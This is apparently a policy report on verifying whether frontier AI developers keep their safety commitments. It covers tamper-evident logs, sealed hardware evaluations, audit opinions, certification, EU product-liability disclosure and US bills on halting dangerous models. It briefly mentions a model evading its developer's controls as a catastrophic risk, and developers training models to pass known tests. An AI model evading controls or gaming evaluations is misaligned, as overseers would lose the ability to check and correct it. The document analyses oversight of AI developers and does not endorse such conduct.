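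Homewood and colleagues had identified this kind of self-censorship as a significant limitation of compliance reviews. Employees may fear retaliation, worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement or doubt that speaking up will change anything. Companies can respond by offering private interviews, anonymous reporting and whistleblower protection, and by explaining clearly what staff may tell a reviewer. A written list of permitted subjects would help most after these dismissals. Employees on OpenAI's approved list at least know that they may talk to Apollo, though the list could make everyone else more cautious.

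### Making records checkable without handing them over

Some of these disputes would matter less if outsiders could check a developer's records without reading all of them. Cryptography can help, most simply through a tamper-evident log, which makes later changes to the records detectable.

The log relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short code, or hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and finding a different file with that hash is practically impossible. The developer computes each new hash from the latest entry together with the previous hash:

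new hash = H(previous hash, latest entry)

If someone alters an old entry, every later hash changes. The developer could still recompute the whole chain in secret, so it should send the latest hash to an outside party, perhaps every day. That party learns nothing about the contents but can later prove what the log's hash was on each date it received one.

The developer can arrange the hashes in a tree (a Merkle tree) so that an auditor can check one entry without reading the others. It joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries takes 20 rounds of pairing, so an auditor needs only the entry and 20 other hashes, one from each round, to recalculate the final one. At 32 bytes per hash, those 20 hashes take up 640 bytes. The developer should add a random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, if an entry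 could only be "pass" or "fail", an outsider who obtained its hash could hash both words and see which one matched.

Suppose the fictional developer had logged every evaluation this way, along with a hash of the model it tested. Once an auditor asked for the report on the final version, the developer could not have inserted a backdated entry without changing a hash that an outsider already held. It also could not have passed off the checkpoint report as a report on the released model, because the two models have different hashes.

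An auditor cannot tell from the log whether an entry was true when someone wrote it, or whether a test missing from the log was run. A developer could reduce the second problem by programming its release system to reject any model without a matching evaluation entry. The auditor would then have to check that system and any way of overriding it, a much smaller task than searching all the company's records.

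Tests in sealed hardware can address the problem of false entries. Some processors can create a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The processor can also sign an attestation, a statement of exactly which program is running inside. A sealed evaluation could work as follows:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on the testing program and calculate its hash.
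2. The processor attests that it is running that program, and both sides check the signature.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted model and the auditor sends in the encrypted test questions.
4. The program runs the test and releases only the result, with a signed record of the hashes of the model, the questions and the program.

The auditor never receives the weights, and the developer never sees the questions, so it cannot train the model to pass them. The signed record would also show the fictional developer's omission, because the hash would be the checkpoint's, not the released model's.

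A pass would still mean little if the test questions were weak, even if the result was authentic. The attestation also does not show which model customers receive. To check that, the auditor would have to compare the hash with the files on the servers that run the public service, or those servers would have to produce their own attestations.

Both sides must also trust the processor's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such hardware. Running a large model on this hardware can also be slow or expensive. Protected areas on ordinary processors are poorly suited to large models. Some newer AI chips have a protected mode, but the largest models need many chips that constantly exchange data.

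Sealed testing is also a poor way to explore. A human assessor who gets a strange answer can ask a follow-up question, look at the training data or talk to an engineer, but a sealed program runs only what both sides agreed beforehand. Sealed testing suits a fixed, repeatable requirement, such as the fictional developer's requirement to evaluate every final version. An assessor looking for a risk that nobody has yet written a test for still needs access to the company's people and systems.

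## When the evidence is withheld or does not exist

An auditor asks the fictional developer for the report on its biological-misuse evaluation of the released model but does not receive it. The developer may never have run the evaluation, may have run it without keeping a record, or may have a report that it refuses to show.

Some evidence can directly show that staff skipped the evaluation, such as a release ticket on which a manager wrote "waived". Dates can also show it. If training ended on Monday night, the developer released the model on Tuesday morning and the evaluation takes three days, nobody could have finished it before release. An auditor who has only searched and found no report knows much less, because staff may have filed the report somewhere else.

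### When silence counts against a developer

A missing record is strong evidence that staff skipped a step only when the record would almost certainly exist if they had taken it. The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is. It is the probability of finding no record if staff skipped the step, divided by the probability of finding none if they took it.

Take the earlier figures for the evaluation log: an 80% chance that staff ran the evaluation, and a matching entry 95% of the time if they had and 2% of the time if they had not. The auditor searches the log and finds no entry:

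likelihood ratio = 0.98 / 0.05 = 19.6

odds that staff skipped it = (0.20 / 0.80) × 19.6 = 4.9

Odds of 4.9 to 1 are a probability of 83%, up from 20% before the search. Other kinds of silence are much weaker evidence. The table uses assumed figures, and every case starts from a probability of 20%.

| What the auditor does not get | Chance of this if staff ran the evaluation | Chance of this if they skipped it | Likelihood ratio | Chance that staff skipped it |
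|---|---|---|---|---|
| An entry in a reliable automatic log | 5% | 98% | 19.6 | 83% |
| An entry in a log that misses half of all runs | 50% | 98% | 2.0 | 33% |
| A chat message that mentions the result | 70% | 98% | 1.4 | 26% |
| The log itself, from a developer that usually shows its logs | 10% | 60% | 6.0 | 60% |
| The log itself, from a developer that never shows its logs | 100% | 100% | 1.0 | 20% |

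The auditor should therefore check how reliable the log is before drawing conclusions from a gap in it. In the fictional case, the log contains the checkpoint's run. If it also contains every evaluation of the developer's earlier models, the missing entry is hard to explain innocently.

One problem with this reasoning, shown in the second row, is that bad record-keeping protects the developer. The best solution is to require the record as well as the step. A developer that cannot produce a required report has then failed a requirement, whatever the auditor believes about the evaluation.

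A refusal to share evidence counts against a developer only to the extent that it is unusual. If a company never shows its logs to anyone, its refusal to show them to an auditor reveals nothing about whether staff ran the evaluation. But the auditor should not reach a favourable conclusion either, because there is still no evidence that they ran it.

### From more searching to withdrawal

An auditor who cannot get the expected evidence has five options, and should normally consider them in this order:

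1. **Seek other evidence.** A large evaluation uses a lot of computing time, so the billing records might show whether one took place. The developer might also agree to show a redacted log.
2. **Narrow the scope.** The auditor and the developer can agree to leave out the commitments on biological misuse, provided the report says so prominently.
3. **Qualify the opinion.** The auditor gives a favourable opinion "except for" the part in question.
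4. **Disclaim an opinion.** The auditor reports that the evidence does not support any opinion.
5. **Refuse the work or withdraw from it.** The auditor does not start, or stops before reporting.

Narrowing the scope is the easiest option to abuse. It is reasonable if the auditor lacks the expertise to assess biological evaluations and both sides agree on the exclusion at the start. But if the auditor has already found that the report is missing, excluding biology would produce a clean audit that omits a serious gap.

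An auditor can refuse an audit before it begins. IDI's *Tool 12.b Monitoring Tool FA* (2025), a checklist for public-sector financial audits, requires managers to agree to give the auditor all the relevant information they know of, anything else the auditor requests, and unrestricted access to staff. If the proposed terms limit the audit in a way that the auditor believes would lead to a disclaimer, in which the auditor gives no opinion, the auditor should normally turn the work down.

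The choice between a qualified opinion and a disclaimer of opinion depends on how much of the assessment the problem affects. Accountants use the term "modified opinions" for both of these and for adverse opinions, while IAASB's *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (ISAE) 3000 (Revised)* uses "modified conclusions".

| Problem | Limited | Pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a material deviation | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion: the developer did not comply |
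| The auditor could not obtain evidence, and the gap could be material | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

If the problem is immaterial, the auditor does not modify the opinion. CPA Ireland, a professional body for accountants, stresses that whether a material problem is also pervasive is entirely a matter for the auditor's judgement.

Under IRBA's *ISA 705 (Revised), Modifications to the Opinion in the Independent Auditor's Report*, a standard for financial audits, effects are "pervasive" if they are not confined to specific parts of the financial statements, if they are confined but represent or could represent a substantial proportion of the whole, or if they concern disclosures that are fundamental to readers' understanding.

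Suppose the fictional developer's framework contains 40 commitments and the auditor can see every evaluation log except the one for the biological evaluation. The auditor cannot check one commitment in 40, which suggests a qualified opinion. If the developer withheld every evaluation log, the auditor could not check most of what matters in the framework and should disclaim an opinion.

But counting commitments can mislead. A government department that wants to know whether the model could help a terrorist cares more about this commitment than about most of the others combined. An auditor could reasonably treat the gap as pervasive, by analogy with the third test, because it is fundamental to the department's understanding.

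The table also shows an incentive to withhold evidence. A developer that has broken most of its framework gets an adverse opinion if it shows the auditor everything, but only a disclaimer if it withholds the evidence. "The auditor could not form an opinion" sounds much milder than "the developer did not comply". Auditors can reduce this incentive by stating exactly what they asked for and who refused it. Readers should treat a disclaimer that the developer caused as a bad result.

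A qualified opinion needs the same care because an auditor may issue one either for a breach ("except that nobody evaluated the final version") or for a gap in the auditor's own knowledge ("except that we could not inspect the evaluation log").

### The access rule for certifiers

A certifier cannot issue a certificate with an "except for" in it, so the question of access has to come earlier. Clause 8.4.2 of ISO/IEC 42006, which NABCB reproduces, sets out what must happen before a certification audit:

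1. The certifier asks the client to report any information about its AI management system that it cannot show because the information is confidential or sensitive. This could include source code, raw data, or records of how well controls work.
2. The certifier decides whether it can audit the system adequately without that information.
3. If it cannot, it must tell the client that the audit cannot take place until the client grants suitable access.

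The two sides must also agree on safeguards for sensitive information and trade secrets as part of the certification agreement.

Suppose the fictional developer says that its evaluation logs contain dangerous biological details. The certifier could accept redacted logs that show only the name of each test, the date and the model's identifier. From these, the certifier could still tell that staff tested the checkpoint and not the released model. If the developer refused to show even the identifiers, the certifier could not check the requirement and should postpone the audit.

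An important advantage of this rule over a disclaimer is that a client that withholds essential evidence gets no certificate to advertise. The rule also settles arguments about access before the work starts, whereas Apollo and OpenAI were still disagreeing about the scope of their assessment weeks after announcing it.

The main weakness is that the certifier depends on the developer to report what it is withholding. The developer could declare nothing and then refuse a request halfway through the audit. The auditor would have good grounds to object, because certifiers must require developers to arrange access to all processes, records and personnel. If the audit team leader finds that the audit cannot meet its objectives, ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the leader to report this, and the certifier can then change the scope or end the audit.

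The rule also applies only to information that exists. If the developer has no report because nobody ran the evaluation, there is nothing to arrange access to, and the auditor should record a nonconformity instead.

### Court-ordered disclosure in the EU

Auditors can refuse to give a favourable opinion, but they cannot force a developer to hand over a document, whereas courts can. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, gives people harmed by a defective product a way to obtain evidence from the company they are suing.

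The directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person has a right to expect or that the law requires. Claimants can recover for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property they do not use exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of non-professional data.

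The new rules apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", while the old directive covered only products from before that date, so neither would have covered a product launched on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May.

Suppose someone uses the fictional developer's model to make a toxin and poisons a neighbour, who sues the developer. The neighbour must present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible, perhaps chat records in which the model gave instructions. If the neighbour then asks, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may read a document or attend a hearing.

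The developer may even have to create a document. According to the recitals in the text that the Council of the European Union published, disclosure covers documents that a defendant must produce by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. The neighbour could ask for a list of every biological evaluation, with its date and the version tested, and any missing evaluation would be obvious from the list. The court probably could not order the developer to run the missing evaluation, because that would create new evidence.

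### Five presumptions and how to rebut them

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But in five situations the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both. The defendant has a right to rebut every presumption. The directive does not list what would be enough to rebut one, so the last column gives plausible examples.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes | How the developer might rebut it |
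|---|---|---|
| The developer did not disclose evidence it had to disclose | The product was defective | Other evidence that the model was as safe as people had a right to expect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective | Evidence that the breach did not make the model unsafe |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | The product was defective | Evidence that what looked like a malfunction came from outside tampering |
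| The product was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage | Evidence of another cause |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both | Evidence that proof is not excessively difficult, that the defect or link is unlikely, or that it does not exist |

The presumption for withholding evidence reverses the incentive in the accountants' table. An auditor's disclaimer may suit a developer with something to hide, but a court presumes that the model is defective if the developer withholds evidence, unless the developer proves otherwise. Unlike a regulator's fine for failing to supply information, this presumption also directly helps the injured person. Rebutting it could be hard, because the best evidence of the model's safety may be in the file that the developer is withholding.

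But the presumption applies to evidence that a developer withholds, not to evidence that never existed. If the fictional developer handed over its complete records, and they showed that nobody had evaluated the final version, it would have obeyed the order, and the neighbour would need another way to make the case.

A breach of the developer's own framework would not trigger the presumption about mandatory requirements, because those must come from EU or national law. A breach of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems could trigger it once those duties apply. The Council's text specifically includes products that lack a legally required means of logging their operation, so the missing log itself leads to a presumption of defect. A developer would struggle to rebut the presumption by arguing that the product was safe in practice, since a product that lacks the safety required by law is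 defective by definition.

The neighbour's best route is probably to argue that proof is excessively difficult. The Council of the European Union names machine learning as one source of technical complexity and gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant must argue that this difficulty exists but does not have to prove it. The claimant then has to show only that a defect or causal link is likely, a lower standard than the high degree of probability that national courts often require.

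The skipped evaluation would help somewhat with that. It deprives the developer of the result it would otherwise have used in its defence, though it does not show that the model was dangerous. The chat records would matter more.

The developer could also argue in its defence that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The relevant knowledge is the most advanced available, not what the developer itself knew. A developer that skipped a standard evaluation could hardly use this defence if the evaluation would have found the defect. Member states may keep or introduce exceptions to the defence, so in some countries it may not be available for every product.

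### What national laws change

The directive works through national laws, and many are late. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished, though Germany had published its Act a week earlier. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, five days before the deadline. Without a national law, a claimant normally cannot rely on the directive against a private company.

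Germany's disclosure rules go further than the directive's. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts can also order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers, service providers and market surveillance authorities. A contractor that ran some of the fictional developer's evaluations could probably receive such an order. It could refuse to reveal its own trade secrets. A refusal would not create a presumption against the developer, but the court could penalize the contractor.

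The German Act also lets a court appoint an independent expert to examine highly sensitive material, such as source code or training data. At first only the other side's lawyers can see the results, and the court then decides how much to admit. This sensibly answers the argument that disclosure would expose a developer's secrets to competitors.

At a parliamentary hearing in April on Germany's draft, before legislators added the expert procedure, the chamber of industry and commerce said the draft had too few safeguards for business secrets. The federation of consumer organisations wanted a right to evidence before a lawsuit begins. Gerhard Wagner, a law professor, saw little practical need for such a right. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026) reports that he expected companies to disclose evidence voluntarily when it would discourage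 a hopeless claim. That is persuasive for developers with good evidence, but a developer that had skipped an evaluation would have no such reason to volunteer its records, and the injured person would have to sue to find out.

National laws may also differ on how difficult proof must be before the presumption applies. According to Eversheds Sutherland, Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from this threshold, which makes the presumption easier to obtain. This may conflict with the directive's general ban on national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own.

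### The presumption that the EU abandoned

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault, such as a breach of a legal duty of care, caused what an AI system did or failed to do. The claimant would have had to show that the defendant was at fault, that the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the system, and that the system's output or failure caused the damage. The defendant could have rebutted the presumption. If a defendant had disobeyed an order to disclose evidence, the court could also have presumed the breach of duty.

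The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, before it became law (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). It would have suited omissions better than the Product Liability Directive does, because it concerned what the defendant had failed to do and not just whether the product was defective. It could also have helped people whose losses fall outside product liability, such as job applicants rejected by a biased recruitment tool, who usually suffer no injury, property damage or loss of data.

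### Silence under New York's hiring law

New York City tried to protect such applicants through disclosure. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify applicants that they use the tool.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether job seekers could find employers' audit reports and notices. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the results and emailed the employers to ask about anything the search had missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both.

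The sample came mainly from employers that had hired Cornell University graduates, so the rate might differ elsewhere. More fundamentally, nobody could tell how many of the other 373 employers should have published an audit.

The law covers a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human decisions. Two employers with identical software could have different duties because their managers use the scores differently. Each employer judges for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders cannot see how it uses the scores.

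Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations for finding nothing. The second column assesses what each would mean legally.

| Possible explanation | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It does not use such a tool | No |
| It uses one but has not heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law does not cover its tool | Only if that decision is wrong |
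| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps the results private | Yes |
| It sends notices by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It published the documents where they are hard to find | Possibly, because the audit summary must be conspicuous |

"Null compliance" means that outsiders cannot establish whether an employer has complied. More searching would not help much, because employers that the law does not cover and employers that ignore it would both almost always have no published audit. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is therefore close to 1, and a missing audit does not favour either explanation.

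Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers could not check whether this was true. The city's enforcement agency was similarly limited because the law relied on complaints and did not let it open investigations on its own. An official audit later criticised the city's enforcement, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

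The published audits may also overrepresent tools with favourable results. They report impact ratios, which divide the rate at which a tool selects or favours one group by the rate for the most favoured group. In US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Only 9 of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. But auditors in a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

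Employers have an obvious reason not to publish a low ratio. Local Law 144 does not prohibit one, but publishing it could help someone bring a discrimination claim under federal law. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum penalty for not publishing at $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case could cost far more. They found an employer that had removed a report showing ratios below 0.8 in two areas. The employer did not reply when they asked about it, and it might have removed the report because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

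Even the published reports omitted 20% of the ratios, as the city's rules allow when a group makes up less than 2% of the data. Most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous groups. The exclusion is statistically sound, since a ratio from a handful of applicants means little, but it leaves those applicants with no information about whether the tool treats them fairly. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also leave auditors to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

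With a small change to its rules, the city could require every employer above a certain size to publish either an audit or a signed statement explaining why it does not need one. The statement would have to cover whether the employer uses an automated tool and how much weight it gives the output. An employer that published neither would then clearly be breaking the law. Some employers might sign false statements, but an applicant or former employee would have a specific claim to challenge. Similarly, because OpenAI published its explanation of why GPT-5.3-Codex did not need misalignment safeguards, critics could say exactly why they thought it was wrong.

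## How sure the assessor must be

An auditor who has the fictional developer's records must still decide how thoroughly to search them and how much doubt to accept before signing a conclusion. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor and the client choose between two levels of assurance, reasonable and limited, before the work starts.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

Assurance levels differ in how much engagement risk the auditor accepts, which is the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion about whether there is a material misstatement. *Assurance opinions on ESG metrics under ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, from the professional accountancy body ICAEW, explains that an auditor giving reasonable assurance must reduce this risk to an "acceptably low level". The auditor then states the conclusion positively, for example that the developer followed its safety framework in all material respects.

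According to Ciferi's *ISAE 3000 assurance engagements guide*, an auditor giving limited assurance mainly asks questions and applies analytical procedures to look for figures that do not fit together. The auditor then concludes that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material misstatement.

In the fictional case, an auditor giving limited assurance might ask the head of biological safety whether staff evaluated every release, and compare the number of releases with the number of evaluation reports. The numbers would match because the checkpoint has a report, so the auditor could truthfully write that nothing had come to their attention. An auditor giving reasonable assurance would be much more likely to open the report and compare its model identifier with the release record.

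Even under limited assurance, the auditor must follow up on warning signs. If an engineer mentioned that training had continued after the evaluation, ISAE 3000 would require the auditor to investigate until they could tell whether there was a material misstatement.

ISAE 3000 leaves auditors to decide what risk is "acceptably low" using their professional judgement, and it sets no numerical probability for either reasonable or limited assurance. Limited assurance can range from slightly more than trivial assurance to just short of reasonable assurance.

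The same amount of audit work would not leave every company with the same probability of an omission, because the result also depends on how likely an omission was before the audit. Suppose an auditor's procedures catch 90% of material omissions and never raise a false alarm. A clean result would lower the chance of such an omission from 5% to 0.5% at one company, but only from 40% to 6.3% at another. The two reports would have the same wording, but a reader of the second would face about twelve times the risk.

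### Four levels for AI companies

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. The costs in the table are their rough estimates, and the last column shows when they thought each level might become feasible.

| Level | Duration | Still taken on trust | Resistance to deception | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company states | Would miss intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
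| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | That the sampled areas are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Can catch favourable results picked selectively, but not sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Catches most concealment | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
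| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | That well-studied cryptography has no unknown flaws | Catches deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

**AAL-1.** The auditors query several versions of one system, read its chain of thought, and can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The company also gives them an organisation chart, signed statements and a few internal documents about that system. They could test the fictional developer's model for biological misuse themselves, but they would probably accept a manager's statement that staff had tested it before release. They typically conclude that they "found no evidence" of a dangerous ability, which resembles the negative wording of limited assurance.

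At **AAL-2**, the auditors can see part of the models' internal workings, samples of training and testing logs, and records of decisions. They interview staff in several departments, repeat some of the company's evaluations, and check that the audited model is the one customers use. An example conclusion at this level is that the auditors "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". The fictional developer would fail that check, so AAL-2 is the lowest level suited to a rule about a particular release.

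At **AAL-3**, the auditors have full access to every model and the authority to examine any system, process or decision. They review major decisions as the company makes them, so they could object to the fictional developer's release before it happened. Someone other than the audited company must pay them.

At **AAL-4**, several independently selected teams carry out unannounced inspections, and the developer's hardware and tamper-evident logs provide evidence that doesn't rely on the developer's word. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China. It would be excessive for finding a skipped evaluation in genuine records, but it could matter if the developer had forged the records.

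Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI generally, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies but set no deadline. These could include, for example, any company that had produced a system within the past year that was less than three months behind the best at the time.

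When the AAL framework was written, AAL-1 was the highest level reached in practice. Since then, METR's study of four companies' internal models and Apollo's four-month assessment of OpenAI have shown some features of AAL-2 but have not fully reached it. Apollo, for example, cannot talk freely to staff. With the most advanced companies still short of AAL-2 in December, early 2027 looks too optimistic for AAL-3.

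One objection to the scheme is that AAL-1 is too shallow to count as an audit. Brundage and colleagues accept that it would not qualify under some other industries' standards, but reply that it still provides meaningful evidence compared with self-assessment alone. That is a good reason to carry out such checks but a weaker reason to call them audits, because a customer who hears that a company passed an audit may not ask at which level.

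Cost is another objection, especially for smaller developers. Brundage and colleagues answer that lower levels of assurance may suit cases where a mistaken conclusion would do less harm, and that automation could make audits cheaper. They also admit that auditors may need to spend more on computing as the stakes rise, which could cancel the saving.

They are more concerned about audits that examine too little of the company. An audit might correctly find that a company's best-known product is well controlled, even though an internal version with broader permissions poses a greater risk. A company can also change a model's filters or tools after the audit without changing the model itself. An AAL-1 conclusion therefore applies to the system the auditors examined and soon goes out of date.

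Another weakness is that each level combines access, time and trust in one number. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had a lot of material but only six days on site, a combination that fits none of the four levels. An audit report should therefore state the level, what the auditors saw and how long they had.

### What a clean sample can support

Auditors below the highest levels check only some of a company's records. If an auditor randomly selects 60 and finds no omission, the true omission rate could still be above zero. At a true rate of p, the chance of drawing 60 clean records is (1 − p)^60. Setting that chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

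p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%

A useful shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of clean records, which here gives 5%.

| Clean records in the sample | 95% upper bound on the omission rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound means that if the true rate were above 4.9%, an auditor would draw 60 records with no omissions less than one time in 20. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 4.9%, because that probability would also depend on what the auditor knew about the company beforehand. If one of the 60 records has an omission, the upper bound rises to about 7.7%.

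Some of EY's samples at Google look too small by these figures. EY allowed an error rate of up to 5%, but even finding no errors in a sample of 30 would have left an upper bound of 9.5% on the error rate.

The calculation assumes that the auditor picks the records at random and recognises every omission. If the developer chooses the records, the bound does not hold. If the auditor notices only half of the omissions, a clean sample of 60 supports an upper bound of about 10%.

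To find missing evaluations, the auditor should also sample from a list of releases rather than a list of evaluation reports, because an evaluation that never took place has no report to sample. The list should preferably come from the systems that serve customers. The auditor should then look for the report that each sampled release should have.

Even a low omission rate can include a decisive omission. If the fictional developer has 1,000 safety records and only the biological evaluation is missing, a random sample of 60 has a 94% chance of not including it. The auditor would correctly conclude that the omission rate was below 5%, since it was 0.1%, but would miss the only gap that mattered. Auditors should sample routine records, such as meeting minutes, but check every release for the evaluations that concern severe risks. Few developers release too many models for this to be practical.

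ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires every certification audit report to carry a disclaimer that the audit relied on a sample of the available information. The disclaimer is accurate but not very informative, because it would be the same whether the auditor checked six records or 600. The word "available" is also an important limit, since an auditor cannot sample records that the developer never kept. A much better disclosure would state how many records were on the full list, how many the auditor checked, who selected them, and which requirements the auditor checked in every case.

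### What courts and regulators must be shown

In most civil cases in England and the United States, the claimant has to prove that a claim is more likely true than not. English lawyers call this standard the balance of probabilities, and American lawyers call it the preponderance of the evidence. A person suing the fictional developer could win even if the evidence left substantial doubt.

Passing an audit would not necessarily protect the developer from liability in such a case. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a proposal for federal regulation, states that complying with a federal regime should not itself create a presumption against liability under state law.

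*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed independent verifiers. Someone injured by a dangerous model could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct, and would have to prove it by "clear and convincing evidence". This standard is stricter than the balance of probabilities but less strict than the criminal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

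What a regulator must show depends on its powers. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce halt a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines as one that is present or impending. The process has three steps:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the risk is too imminent. The order lasts up to 45 days.
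2. The developer can request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
3. The Secretary can then issue a final order, which requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. A court can set it aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

The bill does not define "adequate evidence". The Secretary may appoint the hearing officer, and no court can review a provisional order until there is a final one, except on constitutional claims. A developer could therefore lose 45 days of sales on a fairly weak case that nobody outside the Commerce Department had examined.

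In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The bill would make it harder for the government to block a model. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe, meaning losses above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt the model, and no other agency or official could suspend it.

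The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures for deaths, injuries and damage, so the main difference is who decides and on what evidence. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode at length. Calvin objected that the department would have to explain why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would not have to defer to the department's view. The judge would also have to consider how a halt would harm the developer, but would have no matching instruction to consider factors on the other side.

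Commerce could hardly meet this standard by showing that an evaluation was missing. It would need evidence that the danger was imminent, and the fictional developer's omission leaves the danger unknown. Anthropic's draft would also require developers to test their models, so skipping an evaluation might break that duty, but the breach would not be enough to halt the model. The standard for a halt would therefore favour a developer that knew little about its model over one that had run the evaluation and found a problem.

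thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a reply in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the general approach. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial, that the law should guard against its abuse, and that courts should apply "a meaningful standard". He accepted that the bar could not be so high that nobody ever used the power. He compared the procedure with those for urgent workplace and chemical hazards. The blogger answered that even in workplace cases a court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer, and that mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo.

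Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was less critical. He called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and thought limiting the shutdown power might make sense to people who did not trust the executive branch to use it responsibly. In June, for example, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. According to Lawfare, Anthropic withdrew the models for everyone because it could not reliably sort users by nationality, and the government did not publish the order's legal basis.

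That episode is a strong argument for prompt court review, but a much weaker one for making the government prove its whole case before it can act. A short emergency order, followed within days by a hearing before a judge, would deal with most of the risk of abuse, but neither bill provides exactly that.

Within days, Anthropic was reconsidering parts of the draft. iXBT's *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026) reports that Cimino promised to reassess the risk thresholds and clarify the approach to blocking models. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, criticized the draft from the opposite direction, warning that its lower threshold for counting as a frontier system could cover much of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that no incident the leading labs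 have recently disclosed has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The bill's test concerns future risk, so past losses would not settle a case, but a court might still want evidence of them.

### Requiring the developer to show safety

Other proposals put the burden of proof on the developer. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) argues that a company should have to show that its activities keep each major risk below a level set by the regulator. It suggests illustrative limits of 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock from automation. The idea comes from industries such as nuclear power, where companies in the US must show that a reactor design's expected frequency of core damage is below once in 10,000 years.

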